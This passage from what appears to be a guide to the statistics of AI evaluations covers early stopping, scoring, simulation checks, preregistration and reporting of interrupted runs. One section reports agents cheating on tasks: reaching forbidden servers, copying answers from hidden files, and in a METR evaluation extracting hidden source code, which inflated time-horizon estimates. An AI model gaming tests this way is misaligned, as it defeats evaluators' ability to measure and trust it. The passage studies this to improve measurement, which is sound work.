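This rule would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used on failed attempts, but it would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points by stopping some attempts that went on to succeed. GPT-5.2 Instant saved the most tokens but also wrongly gave up most often, on 6.6% of the occasions when it was on course to succeed. Claude Opus 4.7 saved the fewest tokens, and its rate of wrongly giving up was 2.2%. Models usually recognised failure late. In attempts that would fail, they still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

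A company that uses agents to do work may accept a loss of 1.6 to 4.2 points, but in an evaluation the same loss always biases the model's score downward.

The company can measure this bias by letting a random part of the apparently hopeless attempts continue. Suppose its rule flags 200 of 1,000 attempts, and 400 of the other 800 succeed. It ends 160 of the flagged attempts and lets a random 40 run to the full limit, where 2 of them succeed. Each of the 40 had a 1 in 5 chance of selection, so inverse-probability weighting counts each as five:

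success within the limit = (400 + 2 × 5) / 1,000 = 41%

Counting all the flagged attempts as failures would have given at most 40.2%. The correction has a standard error of about 0.6 points. If none of the 40 had succeeded, the upper limit for rare events would still allow a success rate of about 7% among flagged attempts, or 1.4 points on the total score. The company should have software draw the random part as soon as attempts are flagged, because staff would tend to continue the most promising ones.

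### Attempts ended or excluded for what the model did

Some attempts are cut off or excluded from the score because the model broke the rules. A safety monitor might stop an agent that tries to reach a forbidden server, or a reviewer might find that the agent copied answers from a hidden file. These attempts aren't censored in the Kaplan–Meier sense, because the model's own behaviour caused the cut-off. If the company is measuring how often the agent breaks the rules, these attempts are the events it is counting. If it is measuring ability, it has to decide what the score should mean when an agent breaks the rules.

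Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, fails 30 and cheats on 20. Its score is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 63% if the company discards those attempts. The 63% is a valid estimate of the agent's score without cheating only if it would have solved those 20 tasks at the same rate as the other 80. If it cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve honestly, 63% is too high.

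The choice can matter far more than this. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It estimated the model's time horizon for a success rate of 50% rather than 80%. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids, and it detected more of it than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it scored these attempts:

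| Cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left several informative long tasks with no data. A strong model's estimated horizon depends heavily on such tasks, so removing a few attempts can change the estimate greatly and make its interval very wide.

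Closing the loophole and running the affected tasks again is better than any scoring rule. The company should repeat every attempt on those tasks, including the honest ones. If the agent tends to cheat after getting stuck, repeating only the attempts in which it cheated gives it a second chance at its worst attempts but not at its honest failures.

Rerunning attempts after technical faults can cause the same problem. McFadyen and colleagues reran every attempt in which a single call to the model took longer than 90 minutes. This does no harm if slow servers caused the delay, but if the model was reasoning at length because the task was hard, the rerun replaced an attempt that was probably going badly with a new one.

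## Checking a stopping rule and reporting a stopped run

Before relying on a stopping rule, an evaluator can test it on the results of a finished run, on simulated results, and alongside a live run.

### Replaying a finished run

A replay shows what a rule would have done with results the company already has. It needs a completed run on items like those in the planned evaluation, and it goes as follows:

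1. Shuffle the items, using a recorded seed.
2. Apply the rule to the results in that order, with the same batches and looks as in the planned run.
3. When the rule ends the run, record the score, the interval and the number of attempts.
4. Repeat this for 1,000 different orders.

The bias is the average stopped score minus the full run's score, and the coverage is the share of intervals that contain the full run's score. The company should also record the average interval width and the share of attempts saved, and calculate the bias separately for replays that stopped early. If the log contains the duration of each attempt, the replay can apply the rule to results in the order they would have finished, which reveals completion-order bias that an ordinary shuffle would miss.

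Replays also show how much a rule depends on the order of the items. In Pilditch's three settings with whole marks, optstop saved 57% to 92% of the attempts in the original order, but 96% to 97% in the shuffled replays. His 15 orders per setting are too few to measure coverage, because even if all 15 intervals contain the full run's score, the 95% upper limit for the share of intervals that miss it is 18%.

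A replay's main weakness is that it treats one finished set of results as the truth. Suppose a finished run has 1,000 answers, 700 of them safe. The company replays the faulty five-look rule from earlier, which stops at the first significant difference from 70%. About 96% of the replayed intervals contain the full run's 70%, so the rule looks sound. With new answers from a model whose true rate is 70%, only about 86% of the intervals contain that rate.

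The replay looks better because all the orders use the same 1,000 answers. The running score has to return to 70% by the end, so it varies less before then than a score based on new answers. The 96% is the correct coverage for the mean of this pool, but it doesn't apply to the population mean.

### Simulating runs with a known true rate

In a simulation, the company sets the true rate, so it can check whether the interval contains it. It gives each imaginary prompt its own success rate, drawn from a distribution with a mean of, say, 70% and about as much spread as in a pilot run. It then generates random answers and applies the whole procedure, including the looks, the maximum, the exclusions and the final calculation. It draws new prompts for every simulated run to check how often the interval contains the population mean.

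The simulation should match how the evaluation would actually run. If a manager would extend the run after an unclear result, the simulated runs should include the same extension. If failed attempts take longer than successful ones, simulated failures should also take longer.

The company should try several true rates, because a rule can work well at one and fail at another. Consider a rule that first looks after ten answers and stops once the ordinary 95% interval is narrower than 5 points. At a true rate of 50%, nearly every run continues to about 1,500 answers, and coverage is close to 95%. At a true rate of 99%, about 90% of runs begin with ten safe answers. These runs stop at the first look with a zero-width interval at 100%, which misses the true rate.

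Programming mistakes are another danger. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017), a tutorial for statisticians, mentions a case where correcting one line of code completely changed the results. It recommends starting with a small simulation and including a method whose properties are known. The company could include a fixed sample of 1,000 answers with the ordinary interval. If that interval's simulated coverage is far from 95%, the code probably contains an error.

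A simulation has a margin of error of its own. With R simulated runs and a coverage of p, the standard error of the measured coverage is

√( p(1 − p) / R )

For 95% coverage and 1,000 runs, *When AI Generates Covariates* (2026) gives a standard error of 0.69 percentage points, so the margin of error is about 1.4 points either way. A result of 94% is therefore no cause for concern, but 92% is. The margin is about 4.3 points with 100 runs and about 0.4 with 10,000. It is widest when coverage is 50%, where *Methods for Population Adjustment with Limited Access to Individual Patient Data* (2020) gives a standard error of 1.58 points for 1,000 runs.

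The same formula shows that chance can't explain why Pilditch's 94% intervals had only about 80% coverage in his simulation. The 80% comes from 25 runs in each of 15 conditions. The margin of error is about 16 points for one condition but only about 4 for all 375 runs together, well below the shortfall of about 14 points.

The company should choose the number of simulated runs in advance, because adding runs until the coverage looks acceptable is itself a way of stopping based on the results. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) is a good example of how to report this. It fixed the numbers after a pilot, replaced no simulated data set for any reason, and didn't change the numbers after the main results were seen.

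### Shadow mode

In *shadow mode*, the evaluation runs to its planned end while the software logs when the rule would have stopped it. AISI recommends this as the second of three steps for adopting optstop, after a replay and before letting the rule end real runs. The software also records the reason for each stopping decision, so an evaluator can check a claimed saving.

Shadow mode tests the parts of a live run that a replay leaves out, such as delays, failed calls and results that arrive out of order. Each shadow run costs as much as a full evaluation, so a company can afford only a few, too few to estimate coverage precisely. After ten shadow runs without a miss, the upper limit for the miss rate is still 26%.

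A live run also may not stop where the shadow run would have. In one of Pilditch's tests, a live run ended after 31 of 250 attempts, while a separate shadow run with the same settings would have ended after 20. The model had given different answers in the two runs, although the scores were almost the same, at 7.57 and 7.54 out of 10. Arviv and colleagues warn that this variation makes results harder to reproduce unless evaluators tightly control the randomness.

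### Registering the rule

Once the tests are complete, the company should preregister the rule, which means writing it down and storing it with a date where nobody can change it unnoticed. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US, calls *preregistration* best practice. In its definition, evaluators approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they start setting up the model for testing. If the draft has blanks for the number of looks and the reason for stopping, it is hard to leave these out later.

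If the company tried several thresholds and kept the one that saved the most, it should check that threshold on different data before registering it. The Network similarly advises evaluators to tune prompts on one set of items and test them on another.

In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) tested 28 models on Australian clinical rules, such as which vaccines the government funds for whom. Two days before the first run, he registered a rule for deciding whether the best model was good enough. The model would pass if its whole 95% interval lay above 90% accuracy and fail if the whole interval lay below. If the interval included 90%, he would add more questions.

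In September 2026, after seeing results for 25 models, Epstein raised the threshold to 95%. His clinical reason is that one error in ten is too many for decisions about subsidies, bills and vaccines. He also acknowledges that the change made it easier to reach the verdict "models fail". In the latest version, the best model answered 127 of 137 scored questions correctly, or 92.7%, with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%. The verdict is undecided under either threshold, so the change hasn't affected it. Readers can tell this only because he reports both thresholds and the date of the change.

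The larger fault is that the rule sets no maximum number of questions. If Epstein keeps adding questions and checking the ordinary interval, he will eventually reach a verdict even on a model whose true accuracy is exactly 95%. He notes this problem, which a group sequential design would solve. He also notes that the best of 28 scores is probably partly luck. Planning is hard without a maximum. For example, correcting a single wrong answer key raised his estimate of the number of questions needed for a "fail" verdict from about 205 to about 350.

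### When a run stops without a plan

Many runs end for reasons that no stopping rule covers. The company should then check whether anyone who had seen the results could have influenced when the run ended, and whether the results could have affected the timing in another way, such as through the cost of failed attempts. It can settle much of the first question with a record of who opened the scores and when.

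| Reason for the stop | The results may have influenced it if | What the company can report |
|---|---|---|
| Budget spent | Failed attempts cost more, or a different score would have brought more money | If not, the ordinary score and interval from the finished replicates |
| Provider outage | Certain prompts caused the failures, or staff who knew the score decided not to resume | If not, the same, with a count of the missing answers |
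| Model withdrawn | The developer had seen interim results | If not, the same, for the version tested |
| Raters left | Unsafe answers upset them, or a manager who knew the score let them go | If not, the same, with a check for differences between raters |
| Halt after an incident | Always, for the incident rate and any score related to it | What happened, at which attempt, and limits for the rate |
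| Result looked clear | Always | An anytime-valid interval |

Missing answers can be related to the score even when the outage that caused them is not. Epstein left one model out because the provider rejected all 284 calls. He left out another because 67 of its 284 replies were empty, so its score would have rested on a biased selection of questions. He also excluded timeouts and replies that his software couldn't read, but reported that counting the unreadable replies as wrong would lower Claude Fable 5's score from 82.2% to 81.0%.

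When nobody knows whether the results influenced the decision to stop, the company should assume that they did. Suppose it planned 1,000 marks with no interim looks. The project lead opened the scores after 400 answers, 276 of them safe, and kept watching. After 600 answers, 420 of them (70%) safe, the lead let the pharmacist's contract lapse and the run stopped. Nobody can be sure that the lead would have done the same if the score had been 60%.

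The ordinary interval for all 600 answers is 66.3% to 73.7%, but it assumes that the score had no influence. The company has two safer choices if the pharmacist marked the answers in random order:

- *Go back to the last point before anyone saw the scores.* The run would have reached 400 answers whatever the results were, so these answers are an ordinary sample of fixed size. They give a score of 69% and an interval from 64.5% to 73.5%.
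- *Use a confidence sequence.* The company can calculate a betting interval afterwards, even though it hadn't planned to, as long as it uses a standard staking rule instead of trying several. With the rule described earlier, the interval after 600 answers is 63.3% to 76.2%.

Going back wastes 200 marks, but it gives an unbiased score and, in this case, the narrower interval. It depends on a reliable record of who saw what. Without that record, the company should use the confidence sequence.

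If the order wasn't random either, neither interval is valid. The company can then report only that between 42% and 82% of the 1,000 answers in the pool are safe, because 420 were marked safe and 400 are unmarked.

### Two reports of the same run

A weak report of this run might consist of one sentence:

> The model gave safe answers to 70% of medicine questions (n = 600, 95% confidence interval 66% to 74%).

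The arithmetic is correct, but a reader can't tell that the company planned 1,000 marks or that someone was watching the score. An adequate report adds what the reader needs to judge the interval:

| What to state | Adequate report |
|---|---|
| Estimand | The model's average chance of giving an answer that our pharmacist would mark safe, over the population of questions that our 1,000 prompts represent |
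| Planned maximum | 1,000 prompts, with one answer and one mark each |
| Order and seed | Random order, seed 4821; the pharmacist followed it |
| Looks taken | We planned none. The project lead saw the running score from the 400th mark onwards |
| Stopping rule | None before 1,000 marks |
| Reason for the stop | The project lead did not renew the pharmacist's contract after 600 marks. We can't rule out that the score influenced this |
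| Exclusions | Eight of the first 408 prompts got no answer because of provider errors. Counting them all as unsafe would lower the main score to 67.6%, and counting them all as safe would raise it to 69.6% |
| Estimator and interval | Main result: the proportion of safe answers among the first 400 marks, 69%, with an ordinary 95% interval from 64.5% to 73.5%. All 600 marks: 70%, with an anytime-valid 95% interval from 63.3% to 76.2% |

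The difference can change a decision. Suppose the company requires a safe rate of at least 65%. The interval in the weak report is entirely above 65%, but both intervals in the adequate report extend below it, so the company would need more marks before it could claim that the model passes.

The report should state the estimand first, because the right interval depends on whether the estimand concerns the pool or the population. According to Keller and colleagues, benchmark reports often mix up different notions of performance. For a run that followed a planned rule, the report should give the boundary or the staking rule, or the prior if the analysis is Bayesian, and state whether the score is corrected for early stopping. It should also explain what the company did with a partly finished replicate, link to the registered plan, and give the date and reason for every change to it. If the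 company can publish the individual results in the order of the run, readers can recalculate the interval themselves.

### What current guidance requires

The International Network's guidance from July 2026 covers much of this list. It recommends that evaluators document the number of attempts per item, keep full logs, record the model version and settings, and report a standard error or an interval. But it doesn't require them to state a stopping rule, the number of looks or the reason a run ended, and it gives no advice on interrupted runs. Interpreting results is outside its scope.

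One of the Network's recommendations can create a stop that depends on the results. It advises evaluators to begin with small runs and confirm that the results are roughly in the expected range before starting the full run. This is a sensible way to find faults, but if the evaluator fixes and restarts only the runs with surprising scores, and counts the early results of the others, the final score will be biased towards what the evaluator expected. The Network also asks evaluators to label debugging runs separately from final ones, which prevents this bias if they leave the debugging results out of the score.

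The closest thing to a requirement is in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which presents a reporting format built from a review of 52 papers. Its detailed checklist includes items on how the evaluator handled optional stopping and what they specified in advance. However, *Evaluation Cards* calls the format permissive, and an evaluator can leave fields empty. It also leaves commitments made before a run and changes made during it to separate preregistration systems, so a completed card may contain nothing about stopping.

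Current reports often omit far more basic information. Reuel and colleagues applied their format to about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft open for comment until March 2026, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".
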